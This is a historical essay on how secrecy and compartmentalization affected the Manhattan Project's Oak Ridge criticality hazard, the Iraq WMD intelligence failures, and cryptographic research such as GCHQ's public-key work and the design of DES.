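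The outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and the material is critical. If it is above one, the reaction grows by itself. At 1.1, the rate of fission would increase nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations of neutrons, and each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second.

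How much uranium-235 can be stored safely depends on the shape of its container and what is nearby. A compact container is more dangerous than a long thin one that holds the same amount, because fewer neutrons escape from it. Nearby material can reflect neutrons back, and two containers that are harmless apart can start a chain reaction when stored side by side.

Water makes the largest difference to how much uranium-235 it takes to sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Water slows them quickly because its hydrogen nuclei have almost the same mass as a neutron, so a neutron loses much of its energy in each collision with one. The American standard on criticality safety, ANSI/ANS-8.1, sets a safe limit of 20.1 kilograms for uranium-235 in a single piece of metal. For uranium-235 dissolved in water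 as uranyl nitrate, a compound that the Oak Ridge chemists used, the limit is 0.78 kilograms, about one twenty-sixth as much.

The danger in an accidental chain reaction is a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby while hardly damaging the building. The accident would not resemble an atomic bomb, because a reaction that relies on slow neutrons would give "only a feeble explosion", according to *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the government's 1945 account of the project. *Criticality Accidents* describes a later accident in which three operators received estimated doses of 110, 43 and 19 rem. None showed clear symptoms, and the physical damage came to less than $1,000.

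### Segrè's visit and Feynman's mission

Feynman gives the fullest account of what happened at Oak Ridge. The plant was obtaining its first tiny amounts of uranium-235 and practising the purification chemistry it would use later. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the plant kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist who led a group at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see what the chemists were doing. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep information about the bomb in one place.

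At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranyl nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode. Nobody there had thought of that. Senior staff knew that they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb would work. Their subordinates did not know what the plant was for.

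Army officers had considered the danger and dismissed it. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as 20 kilograms, and they reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material at one time. They did not know that water lowered the amount needed for a chain reaction. Their partial knowledge was worse than none, because it gave them a reason not to ask. *Security Classification of Information* lists such wrong decisions among the drawbacks of need-to-know rules.

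Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes in one room but missed many more on the other side of the same wall, and neutrons could pass between the two stacks. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart.

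Before Feynman left, Oppenheimer named several technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the meeting and understand how to make the plant safe. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the Army met its demands. Those people attended, but a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel in charge wanted him to give them only rules and not explain how neutrons behaved.

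Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and he used Oppenheimer's wording to insist that the staff be "fully informed as to how it works". The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained neutron physics that was elementary at Los Alamos but entirely new to his audience.

The company that ran the plant set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the process. A few months later Feynman returned to check the plans for a new building, whose designers wanted to ensure that no single stuck valve could let uranium accumulate. He could not read the blueprints and did not know whether one symbol meant a valve or a window, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes back and forth, found a fault in their design, and told him he was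 right. By then they knew enough physics to understand why the answer to his question mattered.

### How well the story holds up

Feynman was a gifted storyteller describing events some thirty years old. The best check on his account is Segrè's posthumous autobiography, *A Mind Always in Motion* (1993). Segrè wrote that nobody at Oak Ridge had checked whether the process might accumulate enough material to start a nuclear reaction, and that the local chemists had not considered the danger "because of compartmentalization". He and the chemist Richard Dodson inspected the plant, found several spots that were "outright dangerous" and corrected them. They were under orders not to reveal secret information, but Segrè thought it better to stretch the secrecy rules than to risk a disaster.

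The two versions disagree about why Segrè went. In Feynman's, Segrè went to correct the measurements and noticed the danger by chance. Segrè wrote that Oppenheimer sent him to look for it. Segrè's account of the trip mentions neither the carboy of green liquid nor Feynman's later mission. The two men may have remembered different stages of the same effort, or one of them may have simplified it.

Segrè's testimony is not wholly independent. Feynman's story was already well known when Segrè wrote, and Segrè's preface lists Feynman among the physicists who had published memoirs. But according to his widow, Segrè distrusted colleagues' memories and spent months checking dates and details against his letters and notebooks. His version also differs too much from Feynman's for him to have simply borrowed it.

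Official records support the setting of Feynman's account and what came later. Hawkins and colleagues recorded that Los Alamos badly needed to know how the Oak Ridge plants analysed their uranium, which fits his account of the faulty measurements. By August 1946, managers at K-25, a second separation plant at Oak Ridge, were treating an accidental chain reaction as a serious hazard, according to the Manhattan District's history of the plant. A study that month listed it among ten emergencies that the plant needed procedures for. Almost all the others had already happened, including a complete power failure.

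K-25 was then preparing to raise the uranium-235 content of its product above 90 percent. The director of Los Alamos sat on a three-man committee that recommended precautions, and Groves approved the plan that December and ordered the plant to follow the committee's recommendations. So by 1946 Groves was relying on Los Alamos to judge the safety of an Oak Ridge plant. The district's history does not connect this arrangement with Feynman's visit, so the visit may not have caused it.

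Feynman exaggerated some details. He said the plant would have blown up, but a burst of radiation was the more likely danger. He also put the effect of water at a factor of a hundred, about four times the ratio in the modern standard. Not everyone at Oak Ridge was so ignorant, either. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the engineer Theodore Rockwell recalled working out from open journals, before he arrived, that the project concerned atomic energy. A nuclear reactor had been running on the same reservation since November 1943. Snell and Weinberg (1964) wrote in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* that it went critical earlier than its managers had planned because they had overestimated the critical mass. Experts on chain reactions were therefore working at Oak Ridge, but in a different compartment from the chemists at Y-12.

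An accident in June 1958 confirmed that the danger was real. A solution of enriched uranium leaked into a drum at Y-12 that workers expected to hold only water, and the resulting chain reaction exposed eight people to radiation, five of them heavily, though all survived. By then Oak Ridge had its own laboratories for measuring criticality, as Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* describes, and the government had begun to publish criticality data, but knowing about the hazard was not enough to prevent the accident.

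Two participants agree that Los Alamos scientists found an unrecognized danger of chain reactions at Oak Ridge, and both blame compartmentalization. Feynman is the only source for the confrontation with the colonel and the extent of the redesign.

### A fact that nobody knew to ask for

If the Army had followed Groves's rule strictly, it would have told the chemists about slow neutrons, because they needed the information to do their job. But nobody was in a position to see that they needed it. The physicists understood criticality but had not seen the tanks, and the chemists who worked beside the tanks every day did not know that the amount of liquid in them mattered.

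A procedure for requesting information would not have helped the Oak Ridge chemists, because they had no hint that there was a safety fact to ask for. The FBI investigators of 2001, by contrast, could at least tell that the analyst was withholding something.

In both versions of the story, the remedy was to send someone who knew the physics to look at the plant. That happened by luck if Feynman was right about the reason for Segrè's trip, but if Segrè was right, Oppenheimer had foreseen the problem. Segrè's version is a point in favour of compartmentalization, because one director with a view of the whole project could compensate for everyone else's ignorance. But it also means that the plant's safety depended on one very busy man thinking of the right question about a site more than a thousand miles away.

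The colonel's preference for rules without reasons had some merit. Many people follow safety rules that they could not derive, and a good rule about spacing could have covered boxes on both sides of a wall. Feynman objected that whoever writes the rules has to foresee every arrangement, while people who understand the reason can recognize a dangerous one that no rule mentions, as the engineers with the faulty valve did.

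The explanation also did little harm to security. Physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 by 1940, and Feynman could describe it without explaining how to build a bomb. He did reveal that the effect applied to the material in the plant's own tanks.

### Whether compartmentalization delayed the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade the American government to study uranium, became the best-known critic of compartmentalization. He had led the effort in 1939 to keep fission research out of the journals, but he objected to secrecy among colleagues on the same project. After the war he argued that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because scientists in different compartments failed to realize that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon.

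Szilard could not prove his figure, since nobody could run the project again without the rule. There is better evidence that information moved too slowly. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee. Briggs locked the papers in his safe and did not show them to the committee's members. In the summer of 1943 the governing board at Los Alamos considered scheduling impossible because the estimates it received of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were so vague and contradictory. Hawkins and colleagues reported the board's warning that this "blind operation" would certainly cause unnecessary delays.

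The 1941 delay supports Szilard more than the 1943 confusion at Los Alamos does. The delay postponed the decision to build the separation plants, and everything else had to wait for their uranium. The confusion may have wasted effort without changing the final date, because Oak Ridge did not finish producing the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb until July 1945.

Groves rejected the criticism. In his memoir he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", and he believed it had also made the project more efficient. The project produced two kinds of atomic bomb less than three years after he took charge, but that does not show that compartmentalization helped. One of the project's worst crises arose in the laboratory where he had relaxed the rule.

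By July 1944 Segrè's group had found that the plutonium from production reactors split spontaneously so often that a bomb of the planned design would go off too early. About half of the project's work might have been useless. Los Alamos turned to implosion, a method it had neglected that used explosives to compress the plutonium, and specialists in nuclear physics, explosives and fluid dynamics worked out together how to make it succeed. Scientists who knew only their own part of the problem would have found it much harder to change course. Groves himself had accepted the exception to compartmentation at Los Alamos, so his record supports strict compartmentation between sites more than within a research laboratory.

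### Fuchs, Hall and the price of openness

At least two Los Alamos physicists spied for the Soviet Union, and the Venona messages later helped identify both. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he joined the laboratory, offered information about implosion to Soviet contacts in New York in October 1944.

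The spying by Fuchs and Hall shows that isolating Los Alamos did not contain its secrets. Free discussion there probably also helped them understand how their own work fitted into the bomb, and so what was worth passing on. But stricter compartments inside the laboratory would not have kept the central secret, implosion, from either man, because Fuchs calculated how it would behave and Hall worked on experiments to test it. Before he reached Los Alamos, Fuchs had also spied while working in New York, where he gave the Soviets information about the gaseous diffusion process that K-25 would use.

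Compartmentalization did not keep spies out of Oak Ridge either. George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, worked there from 1944. His role became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death. His job was to monitor radiation, which took him into many buildings. A compartmented site needs people who can go everywhere and notice dangers that the staff of each building would miss, but such people are also unusually useful to a foreign intelligence service.

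## Did compartmentation cause the Iraq weapons intelligence failure?

Compartmentation caused several of the errors that American and British intelligence agencies made about Iraq's weapons before the invasion of March 2003, and it made others harder to correct. But the largest errors survived among people with full access. Unlike the chemists at Oak Ridge, who lacked a fact that physicists elsewhere in their project knew, some of the doubters had seen all the important evidence and lost the argument.

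### What the two governments claimed

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to be their most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it less than a year old.

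The British government had published a dossier on 24 September. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order, and that it had sought uranium from Africa.

After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents by 1992, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program. The agencies were right that Iraq's missiles could fly farther than the United Nations allowed. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles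 Robb, told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq is the fullest public account of how the American errors happened.

### Curveball and the people who doubted him

Almost everything in the estimate about mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, whom American officials called Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon service circulated almost 100 of his reports. It never tried to check whether he was telling the truth, because it considered itself only a "conduit".

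The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, saying he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. In May 2000 they allowed a Pentagon employee on loan to the CIA to meet him for a medical evaluation. The visitor found that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the path he said the mobile factories used.

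The CIA's own biological weapons analysts knew all this. They speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive satellites, and they kept trusting Curveball because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. Analysts at other agencies did not receive the CIA's messages about his behaviour. The estimate called him "credible", by which its drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

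That autumn a German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing his story. The officer passed this on, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources. On 19 December one of his subordinates argued in a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended Curveball, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her and played down the doubts in his written summary.

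Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, after spending days trying to remove doubtful material. The officer who had attended the lunch said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin. Tenet denied it, and McLaughlin did not remember it. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell. The day before the speech, the man who had met Curveball repeated his concerns by e-mail. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", in an e-mail that the Senate Intelligence Committee later published.

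CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. Compartmentation helps to explain why Powell and the other agencies relied on him, but not why the CIA's weapons analysts did, because they had the warnings and discounted them.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235. The Energy Department, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it made such rockets from the same alloy, and the tubes' dimensions matched those of the rockets exactly.

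The department's specialists had a strong technical case. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found the tubes so narrow that a centrifuge made from one would separate uranium poorly. The prototype Iraq built with German help before the 1991 Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country pursuing a bomb had ever run.

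The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design, and that its earlier aluminium centrifuges had also had thick walls. The argument was reasonable, but the agency did not test it fairly. In early September 2002 an officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It later hired contractors to spin the tubes, disputed their first results and accepted a more favourable "correction". When Senate staff asked why the Energy Department had not taken part, a CIA analyst said the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

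The CIA also relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. They said they had not received the Energy Department's August 2001 assessment, which gave the dimensions, and had no access to the international inspectors' information. Better distribution of this information would have helped them, but the WMD Commission thought they should have found the dimensions anyway.

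The other agencies that wrote the estimate knew about the specialists' dissent. The Energy Department circulated its analysis, argued at the drafting meeting and recorded its disagreement in the text, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau. But every agency's view counted equally, and readers could not tell from the phrase "most agencies" that the minority knew more about centrifuges.

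The Energy Department also weakened its own position by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It based this judgment on other purchases and on a report about uranium from Niger that no other agency gave much weight. Its representative later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program.

Classification did make the dissent less visible to the public. The unclassified paper the government published in October 2002 said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. It did not reveal that the Energy Department held this view. Still, newspapers had described the dispute in September, and international inspectors said publicly before the war that the tubes were more likely for rockets.

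### The report that Brian Jones could not read

Brian Jones led the branch of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that assessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In September 2002 he and his chemical weapons specialist objected to the draft dossier. They thought Iraq might well have chemical weapons, but they had seen nothing that justified stating as fact that it was still producing them. Their superiors told them that a new intelligence report, which Jones and his staff could not see, settled the matter.

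The report came from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. According to The Independent, the head of MI6 told Blair twelve days before the dossier appeared about a new source on chemical weapons who was potentially important but "remained unproven". MI6 restricted the report to a few readers to protect the source. The heads of Defence Intelligence could read it, and they let the dossier's firm wording stand. Jones put his objections in writing, but he had never seen the report and so could not dispute it.

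Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the episode in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) quotes his finding that the restriction had kept the intelligence from the few people able to make a full technical judgement of its reliability. MI6's technical staff had given only a preliminary view, which was that the agency should issue the intelligence as coming from "a new source on trial". Butler accepted that senior officials may sometimes overrule specialists, but he thought managers should have arranged for the specialists to see the intelligence.

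Later events support him. A second report from the source described chemical agents in glass containers. In October 2002 sceptical readers pointed out to MI6 that chemical munitions do not normally use glass, and that the description resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. By February 2003 MI6 had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not withdraw his reports until July.

If Jones had seen the report, he could have told his superiors that one untested report was a weak basis for such a firm claim, and they could not have answered by citing evidence he had not seen. He could not have proved in September that the source was lying. He also thought that Iraq probably had some weapons, so his advice would have made the dossier more cautious without reversing its conclusion.

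### What the inquiries blamed

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported first, in July 2004. Its 511-page report drew on more than 200 witnesses and was backed by all nine Republicans and eight Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported that the senators found that the main judgements in the estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence. They blamed "groupthink" and poor analysis. They also accused the CIA of compartmenting reports from human sources too tightly, and thought it was too inclined to withhold information when weighing the risks of sharing.

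Silberman and Robb gave the clearest American example of harm from compartmentation. In July 2002 a source claimed to know about Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Iraq kept these programs apart, so a source who claimed to know about all four should have aroused suspicion. But each American analyst received only the reports on their own subject, and nobody noticed how broad the man's claims were.

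In another case, a source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, supplied a report that seemed to confirm Curveball's. The Defense HUMINT Service declared this source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it. Because reports concealed the identity of sources, analysts had to remember the warning and guess which report it referred to. The source's claim reappeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended the meetings held to check the speech, but did not realize that the claim came from this source.

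In the third example, satellite pictures from March 2002 onward showed more tanker trucks of a type Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons, and analysts concluded that Iraq had resumed producing the weapons. But the United States had begun photographing many more sites that month, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. Some of the apparent increase in Iraqi activity may have come from taking more pictures.

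CIA officers also protected their sources by describing them so vaguely that analysts often could not tell whether five reports came from five people or from one. The WMD Commission wanted fuller source descriptions and more contact between the officers who collect intelligence and the analysts who use it. It also recommended groups of contrarian analysts, who "must be licensed to be troublesome". Butler wanted better checks on MI6's sources and closer use of Defence Intelligence's specialists. According to the Acronym Institute, he also wanted future chairmen of the committee that approves Britain's intelligence assessments to be "demonstrably beyond influence".

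### Access and willingness to listen

An error can survive because the people who could correct it never see it, or because they see it and nobody listens to them. Wider access helps only with the first problem.

| Error | What was missing | Would wider access probably have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's claim of continuing chemical production | Jones's branch could not see the new report | Yes, at least the excessive certainty |
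| The source who claimed to know about every program | Analysts saw only the reports on their own subject | Yes |
| The known fabricator | Users could not connect the warning with his report | Yes |
| The apparent surge in tanker trucks | Analysts did not know how far satellite coverage had grown | Probably |
| Curveball in Powell's speech | Powell did not know of the doubts | Probably |
| Curveball in the estimate | Other agencies lacked the warnings, but the CIA's analysts had them | Uncertain |
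| The aluminium tubes | Army analysts lacked some figures, but the Energy Department had made its case | Probably not |
| The belief that Iraq still had weapons | Only a few Iraqis knew the truth | No |

The last error mattered most. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991, so analysts had good reason to suspect that it was hiding weapons again. That suspicion became an assumption that almost no evidence could overturn. If inspectors found nothing, analysts took that as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. In twelve years the American agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Silberman and Robb contrasted this with the sharing failures before the 9/11 attacks and wrote that the main problem over Iraq was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

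More intelligence from inside Iraq might have cast doubt on the assumption, but after 1998 the CIA had no sources of its own there reporting on these weapons. Even a well-placed spy might not have known the truth, because probably only six or seven senior Iraqis knew of Saddam's decision to stop his programs. His own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons.

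Sharing could also make errors worse. Western intelligence services exchanged reports without identifying their sources, so several services could rely on the same person and believe they had independent confirmation. Curveball's reports about biological weapons also gave false confidence to some chemical weapons analysts, who had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical program but reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Those analysts needed to know how weak Curveball's evidence was, which more copies of his reports would not have shown.

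Forged documents about uranium from Niger show how much an outside reader can contribute. An Italian journalist gave them to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon questioned them. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it quickly recognized the forgery from errors such as misspelled words, wrong titles and a Friday labelled as a Wednesday. Secrecy had delayed this check by keeping the documents from the IAEA, but CIA analysts could have made the same check in October if they had asked for the copies.

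Political pressure is harder to assess. Silberman and Robb found no evidence that it changed the analysts' judgements, and every analyst they asked denied it. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge the commission's remedies without knowing how hard the White House had pushed. The Endowment's earlier *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had argued that the sudden change between older assessments and the October estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The Energy Department's reluctance to deny the nuclear program before a war shows that officials could also hold back without being ordered to, and a colleague with more access would not have removed their incentive to do so.

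### What became of the remedies

Agencies adopted the remedies for poor access fairly quickly. In September 2004 the CIA began to give analysts more detail about where human sources got their information. New rules for national estimates required each collecting agency to review the reliability of the sources used, and a new official oversaw these checks. The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) described British changes, including stronger checking of sources within MI6 and a new professional head of intelligence analysis.

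Congress tried to address the unwillingness to listen in the 2004 intelligence reform act, which also required the agencies to do alternative analysis, a deliberate search for other explanations of the evidence. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued standards directing analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives.

The agencies were using these reforms later that year, when a new estimate concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Two years before that estimate, they had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to build such weapons. The new estimate's opening pages explained how the agencies had reviewed their sources and what terms such as "high confidence" meant. The reversal shows that the agencies could abandon an alarming judgement about a hostile state, but the reforms may not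 have caused the reversal, because the agencies had also obtained new intelligence.

Alternative analysis can work inside a tight compartment. In 2011, before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials gave a fresh team the evidence about his suspected hiding place. Its members were less confident than most of the original analysts that he was there. President Obama ordered the raid knowing of their doubts.

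It is much less clear whether such techniques generally improve accuracy. In 2019, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested one of the best known, in which analysts list several hypotheses and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it made analysts less inclined to favour their first idea, and some sign that it made their judgements less consistent.

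## What did secrecy do to research in cryptography?

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, allows a firmer comparison of secret and open research than the inquiries into Iraq's weapons, which could only estimate what an outside expert might have noticed. Cryptographers working in secret and in the open studied the same problems and sometimes reached the same answers.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
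|---|---|---|---|
| People can exchange secret messages without first sharing a key | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical way to do this with prime numbers | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| An attack on ciphers that compares pairs of messages | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | 16 years |

Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered the principle of public-key encryption, a version of the RSA algorithm and Diffie-Hellman key exchange before academic researchers published them. IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, and kept quiet about it after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA).

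### Public keys, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in cipher first had to share a secret key, the string of numbers that controls the scrambling. Governments sent keys by courier. In 1965 James Ellis joined the part of GCHQ that protects British government communications (Singh, *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*). He drew on a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). The receiver of a telephone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper heard only noise. The sender needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis argued that the same could be done with digital messages, but he had no practical method.

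Clifford Cocks devised a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and publishes only the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15, and the message 7 is sent as 13, the remainder when 7¹⁵ is divided by 15. To recover the message, the receiver divides 13 by 3 and 13³ by 5, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders when divided by 3 and 5 is 7. Choosing the right powers of 13 (here the first and the third) requires knowing the two primes. It is easy to factor 15, but nobody knew a fast way to factor a product hundreds of digits long.

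GCHQ's mathematicians had looked for a method for more than three years. Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, later recalled that he found one in about half an hour after a colleague described the problem. A secret agency could look for the right person only among its own staff. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. But Williamson, who had few people to ask about the work, wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove it secure.

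In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had seen none of the British work, published the general idea and a method of agreeing on keys. Within months Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a practical system, now called RSA, that closely resembled Cocks's. Diffie and Hellman did not have to know who could solve their problem, because they reached people they would not have thought to ask by publishing it. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 readers wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

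GCHQ revealed its work on public key cryptography in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported. The agency did not publish Ellis's two original papers until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

The secrecy delayed public use of the method by a few years at most, when few organizations had computers that could have used it. But the delay was short only because outsiders repeated the work, which the NSA would have preferred to prevent. An internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes says the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", though it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had never seen classified material.

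### A cipher strengthened in secret

The American standards bureau, now called NIST, wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data. It planned to publish every detail, so that security would depend only on the secrecy of the key, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. IBM submitted a cipher it had developed from one for cash machines. The NSA gave the head of IBM's team a clearance and worked with him on the design, as the agency's own historian recorded (Johnson 1998, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*). In 1977 the bureau adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

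DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight S-boxes, which are lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. The other steps only move bits around or add them together, so without the S-boxes an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. Much of the cipher's strength therefore depends on which numbers the designers put in the tables.

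Differential cryptanalysis exploits any unevenness in those tables. An attacker can't trace a single message far through the cipher, because unknown key bits enter in every round. So the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen places. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ without knowing the key.

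The output difference is partly predictable. For each input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even table would produce each output difference twice. In one of the DES tables, a certain input difference produces one output difference eight times and half of the others never. The attacker can link the most likely differences from round to round to predict how a pair will probably differ near the end. A pair that matches the prediction reveals some bits of the key.

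Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's designers knew of this attack by 1974. The team allowed no output difference to occur more than eight times in 32, and wired the rounds together so that a small difference would spread to many S-boxes. The best pattern left to an attacker survives two rounds about once in 234 tries, and it has to survive twelve. The attack therefore needs roughly 234⁶, or about 160 trillion, chosen messages, and few attackers could get a bank's machine to encrypt that many.

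IBM published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but not the reasons for its design. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that DES had been designed to resist, in the late 1980s and began publishing it in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the designers had known about the attack. He wrote that disclosing their reasons would have revealed it, and that it worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

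The silence protected DES users but left users of other ciphers exposed. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL without knowing about an attack that IBM had understood for more than a decade. In 1990 the mathematician Sean Murphy published a way to break FEAL's four-round version with 20 chosen messages. Biham and Shamir (1993) also applied the attack to several other ciphers in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. Leaving other ciphers exposed was partly the NSA's purpose, because weak foreign ciphers were easier to read.

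### What outsiders could check

Many academics suspected that the S-boxes hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that only the NSA could use. The S-boxes were plainly not random, and at a workshop the standards bureau held on them in September 1976, participants learned that IBM's criteria overlapped with classified ones and would stay secret. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) recorded that some participants questioned whether such a cipher should become a standard. According to GCN (2011), an NSA official recalled that the agency had chosen not to submit its own cipher because it expected few people to trust it.

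As far as anyone has been able to show, the academics were wrong about the trapdoor, but they were right about the key. Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possible key. According to declassified documents that Corrigan-Gibbs describes, the NSA had wanted to cut IBM's key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. In 1979 the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the accusation that it had weakened the cipher "totally false". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already reported publicly, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", though it found no tampering with the design.

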